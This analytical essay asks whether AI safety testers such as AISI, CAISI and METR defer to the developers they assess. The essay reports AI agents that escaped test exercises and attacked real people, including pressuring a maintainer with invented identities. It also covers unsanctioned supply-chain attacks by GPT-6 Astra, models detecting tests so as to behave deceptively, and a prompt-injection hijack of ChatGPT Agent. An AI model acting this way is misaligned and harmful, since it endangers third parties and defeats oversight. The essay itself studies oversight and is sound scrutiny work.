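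Cooperation can also get faults fixed. A tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards can tell the engineers, who may be able to block it before the model is released. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. They list none from CAISI. AISI's close relations with the companies evidently haven't stopped it from finding problems and reporting them to the companies, although a company can more easily credit a tester for a fault it has fixed than for one it has decided not to fix.

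Developers also need the institutes for some tests. Ministers argued in 2023 that only governments could test for certain national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A biologist at an AI company may not be allowed to know what a government weapons expert knows. If developers value this help, they have a reason to keep sharing models with the institutes even when the testers tell them unwelcome things.

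### Testers who used to work for developers

At least two of the six leaders named on AISI's website have worked for companies whose models AISI tests. Jade Leung, the vice-chair, led OpenAI's governance team, and Pawan Mudigonda, a research director, was a scientist at Google DeepMind. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. AISI also planned from the beginning to borrow staff from companies. This may create a sharper conflict of interest than ordinary hiring, because a borrowed employee normally returns to her old employer.

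If institute staff who came from AI companies feel any loyalty to them, it may have begun while they worked there, as with former CIA officers on the committees' staffs. That would make it a selection effect. But someone who worked on safety at an AI company may have left because she thought her employer was careless, and she would know where to look for trouble. The institutes also have few other places to hire people who understand the most advanced models, because the companies build them.

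In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Both men left too soon for their cases to support a theory that overseers gradually come to identify with the people they oversee. Their short terms are stronger evidence of the White House's power over the institute than of the companies' power over it.

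That power may affect CAISI's independence more than friendly relations with developers do. In November ABC News reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings could be "altered or muted" in deference to the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the institute more prominence and money.

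But the White House has not always sided with the companies. Earlier in 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Transformer reports that CAISI played only a minor part in the decision. A tester who reports to the White House could be pressured to favor one developer and treat another harshly.

### Why would OpenAI want a better-funded tester?

By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. A company that lobbies for its own overseer invites suspicion, because it may expect the overseer to be lenient or hope that Congress will accept voluntary tests instead of passing stricter rules.

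But OpenAI could also want a better-funded tester because testing is useful to it. CAISI was doing technically difficult work on about an eighth of AISI's budget. A stronger CAISI could find more faults before criminals did, and its tests could reassure customers and the government. We would expect a company to praise either a competent tester or a harmless one, so we can't tell from praise alone which kind a tester is.

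The timing of earlier praise makes it less informative. When Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, strongly endorsed the US AI Safety Institute's mission in August 2024, the company had only just signed its agreement, so he was welcoming the institute rather than reporting on how it had treated OpenAI. Developers' support would mean more if it continued after the institute had published something that lost them customers, or if they asked Congress to let the testers delay a release.

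Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. Transformer says the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish it.

### Fear of losing access

A tester might soften a report because she fears losing access to the company's next model, even if she dislikes the company and thinks its safeguards are poor. She might also soften it because she has come to identify with the company's engineers. In the first case she is responding to an incentive, and in the second her loyalties have changed, but the public could read the same mild report in both.

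The difference between fearing the company and identifying with it should appear in what she says when the company cannot punish her for it. Suppose she finds that a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, and the company says it has fixed the problem. If she is afraid, she might write "the developer has taken steps" in the public report and warn ministers privately that the fix doesn't work. If she identifies with the company, she is more likely to believe it and tell ministers the same thing she tells the public.

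Testers don't need the developer's permission to assess a model that anyone can download. In summer 2026, for example, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If testers soften their reports for fear of losing access, they should be franker about models like this than about equally risky ones that they can test only with the developer's consent. A downloadable model from an American developer would be a fairer test of this than GLM-5.2, because assessing the models of America's adversaries is one of CAISI's duties, and its staff might be harder on a Chinese company for that reason alone.

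The remedies differ as well. A legal right to test models before release would remove most of the fear but do nothing about loyalty. Moving testers between companies, or having a second team check their conclusions, might weaken their sense of belonging, but every team would still need the developer's permission. The House bill includes neither remedy. According to Transformer, it would in effect let CAISI continue its current work with a little more money and more stability.

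## Do the institutes' published findings show deference?

If the testers defer to AI developers, whether from fear or from loyalty, there should be traces of it in what they publish. A critic who hasn't decided in advance what would count can take every friendly report as proof and dismiss every harsh one as an exception. Four signs would count:

- The institute vouches for a developer, asking the public to trust the company on something outsiders can't check, as the intelligence committees' leaders did for the NSA.
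- It softens a finding, so that a problem looks smaller than the evidence suggests.
- It leaves out a finding that the public had good reason to know.
- It treats companies it has agreements with more gently than companies it doesn't.

All of these can have innocent explanations. For instance, a caveat may be accurate, and an institute may leave out a detail because it would help criminals.

Vouching is also harder to recognise here than with the NSA. A senator who says a surveillance program works is plainly helping the agency. When AISI reports that a model is very good at hacking, it warns the public, but it also confirms that the developer has built something powerful, which the developer may welcome.

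### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so dangerous that it started a project costing more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics thought the company was exaggerating.

AISI had tested the model itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

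These results supported much of what Anthropic had said, but AISI gave its figures and explained their limits. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. It also reported that the model had failed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, which a tester who wanted to help Anthropic answer the sceptics could have left out.

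Soon afterwards AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also finish one of its simulated attacks. This was unhelpful to Anthropic, because sceptics were citing GPT-5.5's similar scores as a reason to be less alarmed about Mythos. In November AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and in May it reported that both models had exceeded its forecasts.

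None of this looks like deference, but a developer would be more embarrassed by weak safeguards than by high scores on hacking tests. In December 2025 AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the announcement from AISI's parent department, DSIT, says that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some way around its safeguards, and that protection "still varies across companies". It does not name the companies with weaker protection. It also says that "huge strides are being made", citing the several hours AISI's testers had needed to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation.

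This is the most likely case of softening in AISI's record. A business choosing between two AI products would want to know whose safeguards were weaker, but a criminal would want to know too. The wording also came from the department, which has signed agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind that cover much more than safety, so ministers may have wanted the cheerful tone more than the testers did.

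### When the models attacked real people

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test. AISI had given a hacking challenge to AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, 19 times in total by AISI's count. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

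AISI published its findings a week later, on 4 August, the same day Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so it misbehaved in 1 of its 35 runs and Mythos 5 in 9 of its 43. Most of the actions belonged to one connected sequence, so these figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do this again.

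AISI named the companies and did not vouch for them. It wrote that it had never seen such clear signs of autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting. In October it published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, and described it as an investigation of "alignment failures".

The many caveats in the August report could count as softening. AISI explained that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some agents had also received faulty instructions, which made the task look impossible unless they broke out of the exercise. These caveats shift blame from the developers to AISI, but they are true, and at least one independent critic, the software developer Simon Willison, gave them more weight than AISI did. He wrote that he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions.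 AISI also reported that some agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed, which counts against the models.

AISI was easier on itself. It described the behaviour as something it existed to uncover "in a controlled evaluation", but the agents had been contacting strangers, and AISI noticed through general security monitoring three days after the behaviour began. It also called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". Still, it did not blame the models for everything, which could have protected its reputation. It said it planned to have METR, a nonprofit that also tests AI models, review the incident independently.

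The report is only moderate evidence of independence, because AISI would have struggled to keep the incident quiet. GitHub, which hosted the software project, and the project's maintainer both knew about it. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just admitted to similar incidents in their own tests, so the report probably harmed them less than it would have a few months earlier.

### A result that OpenAI would not have wanted

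A tougher test is whether AISI will publish findings that are hard to reconcile with a partner's own claims. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said its evaluations showed that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

On 28 September AISI reported that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to commit a serious violation in a simulation: a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to spell out which targets were allowed, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

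OpenAI and AISI could both be right. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a separate simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's scenario was much narrower. Still, AISI put the attacks in the title of its post, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A deferential tester could easily have said that Astra had improved overall and mentioned the attacks further down.

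AISI included some points in Astra's favour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Readers need to know this to interpret the result. AISI also noted that OpenAI designs its standard safeguards to block such attacks. This might reassure a hurried reader too much, since AISI had switched those safeguards off for the test and was describing what they were meant to do.

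The timing was less impressive, because AISI had tested Astra before its release but posted these results more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing it. Companies print some of AISI's findings in the documents they publish with a new model, so the public may have been able to learn of these results earlier. Even so, when a tester waits to publish, the developer gets to describe the model first.

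### Has AISI ever called a release unwise?

AISI's hardest hacking test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it in mid-November, and the results came out on 1 December, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

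AISI again listed many reasons for caution. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the simulation had no human security team and that some Windows protections were off. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI still said the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, rather than using these limits to play the result down.

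Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the simulation, told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It also wanted them to patch exposed systems within hours. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI had likewise advised organisations to install updates and control access to their systems. All this advice is for people who might be attacked using a model. Neither AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview nor its August report includes a judgement on whether the developer should have released the model, and the press accounts of its two Astra results mention none.

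AISI does not think that judging releases is its task, though a critic could fault it for telling the public to guard against misuse of AI while avoiding discussion of the companies whose models make that misuse possible. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, said that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. AISI saw itself as an independent check on companies' claims and a "constructive partner" that helped them improve. DSIT said that the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was not intended to make policy recommendations. Ministers had ruled out a role in release decisions in 2023, before the institute's staff had worked with any company for long. So AISI would probably say just as little about releases if its testers disliked every developer.

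In the same 2024 post, AISI said it had begun to identify capability thresholds, meaning abilities that pose a severe risk and should trigger certain actions. It wanted to define in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed one. AISI mentions no such threshold in its evaluation of Mythos Preview. If AISI published its thresholds, it could announce that a model had crossed one and still leave the decision about release to others. Readers could also see whether it ever moved a threshold to suit a partner.

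### CAISI on Chinese and American models

CAISI's record looks worse, at least on whether it treats partners more gently. It has published several assessments of models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, neither of which is among its known partners. It published one on three DeepSeek models in September 2025, one on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that December, and one on DeepSeek V4 Pro the next year (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

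| Assessment | Unfavourable findings | Favourable findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models on performance, cost and security; repeated more Chinese government narratives | Downloads growing fast |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind leading American models on hacking and software tasks; heavily censored in Chinese | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models; weaker than DeepSeek's own figures suggested | Cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 tests |
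| Kimi K3 | Behind leading American models on hacking | |

An attacker can sometimes "hijack" an AI agent by giving it malicious instructions that draw it away from the user's task. In 2025 CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. Earlier, in July 2025, it had also found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product of its partner OpenAI. By combining these flaws with a hijacking attack, CAISI got past the product's protections about half the time.

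CAISI published the DeepSeek finding under a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks". The announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". OpenAI itself disclosed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and presented them as an example of successful collaboration.

CAISI's private report to OpenAI was reasonable, because it let the company fix the flaws before criminals found them. But the two companies' flaws became public in very different ways, and only OpenAI got to explain its own.

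National policy explains this at least as well as deference. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to research and publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In late 2024, before Trump returned to office, the American institute and its British counterpart released joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI does not seem to have published a similar report on a single American model since 2025, although it still works with both companies. If its staff had gradually grown fond of the developers, the change would probably have been gradual too, but it followed a change of government.

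The testers' figures also don't always favour American companies. CAISI introduced Kimi K2 Thinking as a model that "still lags behind leading U.S. models", but its own results show the model beating Anthropic's Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, and in 2026 that the newest one was usually cheaper. It also said it had chosen its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance rather than on the basis of the results. So politics seems to have had more influence on which models CAISI wrote about and how officials presented the results than on what its staff measured.

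AISI has no such orders to write about Chinese models, and it has been no harsher about them than CAISI. In July 2026 AISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, but its estimate covered five subjects, including science and mathematics, so the two figures don't show that either institute was biased.

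To test properly whether the institutes treat partner companies more gently, a researcher could take equally serious findings about partners and non-partners, remove the companies' names, and ask readers to rate how alarming each report sounds. The institutes have not yet published enough about comparable models for this test.

### Orders from the White House

In June 2026 administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. The White House had also made CAISI take down its announcement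 that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The joint report on Kimi K3 still came out the next month, so the halt was only partial. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so publishing the report fitted the president's AI plan.

CAISI was also short of leaders who might have resisted. The White House had removed the centre's director in April, and his successor resigned within months. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent director and that the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the news agency that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

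CAISI's silence was ordered from above, so it is not evidence that the testers identified with developers. Identification would change a tester's own judgement, whereas this order stopped CAISI from publishing its staff's judgements, whatever they were. The order also held back any results that a developer would have liked people to see. According to the Hindustan Times report, OpenAI wanted a stronger CAISI and had told officials that the centre's power was worth preserving.

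Critics still have reason to fear that CAISI will mute its findings to suit the industry. Some of Trump's AI advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. An official who believes this can tone down a report when he reviews it, even though no tester has changed her mind. That would be capture in the broad sense, through the testers' superiors. The staff might also learn what the White House will accept and stop writing anything else. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

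Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, raised a different concern with the Associated Press. He said the administration was treating the safety of AI models as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy and leaves decisions to the president's officials. In his view, this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A report withheld on national security grounds could spare a developer embarrassment even if nobody at the White House intended to help it.

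But the administration has not reliably done what the companies want. It delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and CAISI had little say in that decision, according to Transformer. Muted findings could serve the whole industry, one favoured company, or officials who want to control what the public hears.

### What outsiders cannot see

The public has seen reports on only a few of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations. The unpublished ones could be milder. They could also be the most alarming, because the institutes have good reasons to withhold details that would help somebody build a weapon. So the published reports could make the institutes look tougher or more lenient than they are.

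Outsiders also cannot see most of the institutes' private advice. AISI might have urged OpenAI to delay Astra, or told ministers that a company's safeguards were poor, and still published a neutral list of results. A tester who fears losing access would behave this way, but so would one who thinks a private warning is more likely to work.

Readers also cannot easily tell how much a report changed before AISI published it. In 2024 AISI said it needed regular technical discussions with a company before and during testing, and enough time to report its results to the company before release. These conversations let a company correct mistakes, but also argue for gentler wording.

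AISI may already have the documents a researcher would need to check this. It said in the same post that before it receives a model, it writes and approves a draft report that includes the kinds of headline claims it expects to make. If it gave a parliamentary committee both the drafts and the final reports, the committee could see which claims had become milder and ask whether the changes came from the test results or from the developer.

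## Does working inside an AI company make evaluators more deferential?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams of outside evaluators work inside the companies. AISI and CAISI mostly examine models that developers send them. Embedded evaluators can also examine how a company trained a model and how its staff use it before release, and they can question the people responsible. They may also socialize with those people every day, which critics of intelligence oversight would expect to make them more deferential.

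### Why test from the inside?

Testing a finished model reveals little about what it did during training, or what it does for the company's own researchers before its release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. A tester who waited for their release could not have examined them by then, though Anthropic's staff were already using such models in their work.

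Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in the test and differently afterwards, and concluded that evaluators needed deeper access. Apollo also argues that an outsider could review a confidential training run and report only the conclusion, which would make the developer's claims more credible without revealing its methods to competitors. The public would then have to take the reviewer's word, as it does with intelligence committees.

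In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed bringing outside evaluators into the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

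METR, the nonprofit that AISI wanted to review its own incident, had already tried the idea on a small scale. Early in 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's latest report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, sent one researcher each to do the same at OpenAI.

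### What did the two companies agree to?

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

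SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. SecureBio therefore has an incentive to satisfy the company, regardless of how its staff feel about the people they work with.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

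- Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training.

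The terms are clearest for METR's work at Anthropic and for Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI:

| | How long? | Whom can it question? | What can it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No end date reported | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it may dispute |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; it can ask for others | Two reports; OpenAI can seek redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
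| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo has also agreed to limit what it publishes from conversations with employees. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week in August, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The rule keeps unverified claims out of Apollo's reports and gives OpenAI advance notice of what its staff have been saying. An employee who isn't on the approved list may approach an assessor, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

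Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. "Imagine being an 'employee'" with no Slack and only approved coworkers to talk to, she told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact that six technology companies had signed with President Trump in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord calls for independent assessments of safety controls, which is less than Altman had promised.

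METR had wanted to survey misaligned behaviour across OpenAI much more broadly, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Like the embedded reporters in Iraq, the assessors could be candid about what they see and still not give the public a fair picture of the whole.

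If closeness is what changes an evaluator's judgement, OpenAI's terms are safer than Anthropic's. An Apollo researcher who meets a few approved employees over four months is less likely to start feeling like a colleague than a METR researcher with a desk at Anthropic and no announced leaving date. But the Apollo researcher also depends more on what OpenAI chooses to show her, so the tighter terms would make her defer for lack of information, as the CIA's overseers did before 1975.

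### Are they like bank examiners?

Like the resident bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares it, METR's team works in the company's offices, reads internal documents and needs employees to explain them. The comparison is slightly awkward for Anthropic because staff of the New York Fed complained that its examiners had deferred to the banks.

The comparison is weakest on authority. A bank doesn't choose its regulator and can't ask it to leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily. If METR finds a serious problem, it can only tell Anthropic and then the public.

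METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it publishes its judgements. Other researchers can criticise them right away, at least where Anthropic lets METR show the evidence. Bank regulators normally keep their examination ratings confidential, so an examiner who has become too lenient with a bank might go unnoticed for years.

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objected to the comparison on grounds of scale. Large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. His company sells security services, so he has some interest in a larger market for audits, but his point about staffing is hard to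 dispute. An overloaded evaluator has to ask somebody what is worth reading, and Anthropic's employees are best placed to tell her.

Anthropic's arrangement also lacks the second supervisor that let researchers spot lenient state bank examiners. METR is so far the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access, so nobody else outside the company can repeat its work and see whether they would have been tougher.

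### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them?

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose the organisations that assess them. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. A company that chooses its evaluators can exclude aggressive ones instead of having to win them over later. Party leaders create the same kind of selection effect when they pick intelligence committee members.

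OpenAI doesn't seem to have picked the evaluators on its list for their leniency. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of the terms, calls them four good picks. METR had embarrassed OpenAI in August by publishing a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI still invited it back.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donors. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It does take benefits in kind. Under *Featured Research* on its home page, METR says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and "tokens", the units in which they measure use of their models. Refusing payment protects METR's income if it angers a company, but the company could still withdraw access, which METR needs for much of its work and can't buy elsewhere.

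Reports of the November agreements don't make clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a large financial reason to stay friendly. Goodfire's refusal, though, suggests that its owners value their independence or expect a better price.

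As at AISI and CAISI, some evaluators used to work for the developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI. Evaluators also tend to worry about the same catastrophes as the companies' safety researchers. This could make them stricter, because an evaluator who thinks advanced AI could kill people has good reason to be hard on a company that builds it carelessly. But she might also be slow to doubt a company whose leaders say they share her fears.

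Mother Jones finds it telling that OpenAI and the assessors call their work "collaborations" toward shared standards. METR uses similar language. Its home page lists its reviews of Anthropic, including the most critical one, and its investigation of the Hugging Face attack under "Partnership". METR evidently still publishes unwelcome work under that label, so the label is a poor guide to an evaluator's loyalties, as the word "partner" is for AISI.

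### METR's reviews before and after

METR's reviews from May and November are a better guide. Each covers the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI automating research and development.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field was very low. METR replied in May that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, METR still agreed that the risk was very low.

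Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to METR's review. METR published that review alongside a new one that anticipated the changes, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* repeats the verdict that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Because both reviews are public, readers can check whether METR softened its criticism after talking to the company, which they can't do with AISI's reports.

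On 5 November METR published its review of the same section of Anthropic's August report. It had read both the public version and a private one, and said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This criticism is at least as serious as the one in May, when METR faulted Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusion.

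On the same day, METR published a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

METR discounted some of what Anthropic's employees told it. In informal polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had given them with little effort. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than the study. After reading it alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules,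 she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a conclusion that a deferential evaluator would probably have left for Anthropic to announce.

None of this suggests that METR grew gentler as its access grew, but the comparison has several weaknesses. METR began the acceleration study on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish described the two as separate. The earlier period also included embedding, since METR's researcher had spent three weeks inside Anthropic before the critical review in May. Different people may have written the two reviews, and a proper comparison of tone would need many more.

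It is also unclear how unwelcome the November findings were to Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be pleased to hear that its research had doubled in speed. Its chief executive was arguing that AI was advancing dangerously fast, and METR had just supplied evidence for this. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's complaint that the August report understated the acceleration is better evidence of independence than METR's headline figure, because a company is unlikely to welcome being told that it misinformed the public.

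A sceptic could point out that METR's researchers moved towards Anthropic's view. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they hadn't expected substantial acceleration, but came to agree with the company after spending 11 weeks with its data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. They also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data and did analysis for the study. One would expect this sequence if the insiders had won them over, but also if the insiders were right and had the data to prove it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that members of METR's team still disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence, so they hadn't all adopted the company's view.

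Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this study, unlike the embedded team's work, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR could say only what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and which findings depended on them. It acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

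METR had asked readers for much less trust earlier in the year. In May it published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report says that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The two studies covered different subjects, so they don't show a trend. But it makes sense that the most revealing material would also be the hardest to publish, so evaluators with deeper access may have to vouch for more findings without being able to show the evidence.

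METR handled this position more carefully than Feinstein had. It vouched for its estimate but gave a wide range and said the missing evidence was a problem.

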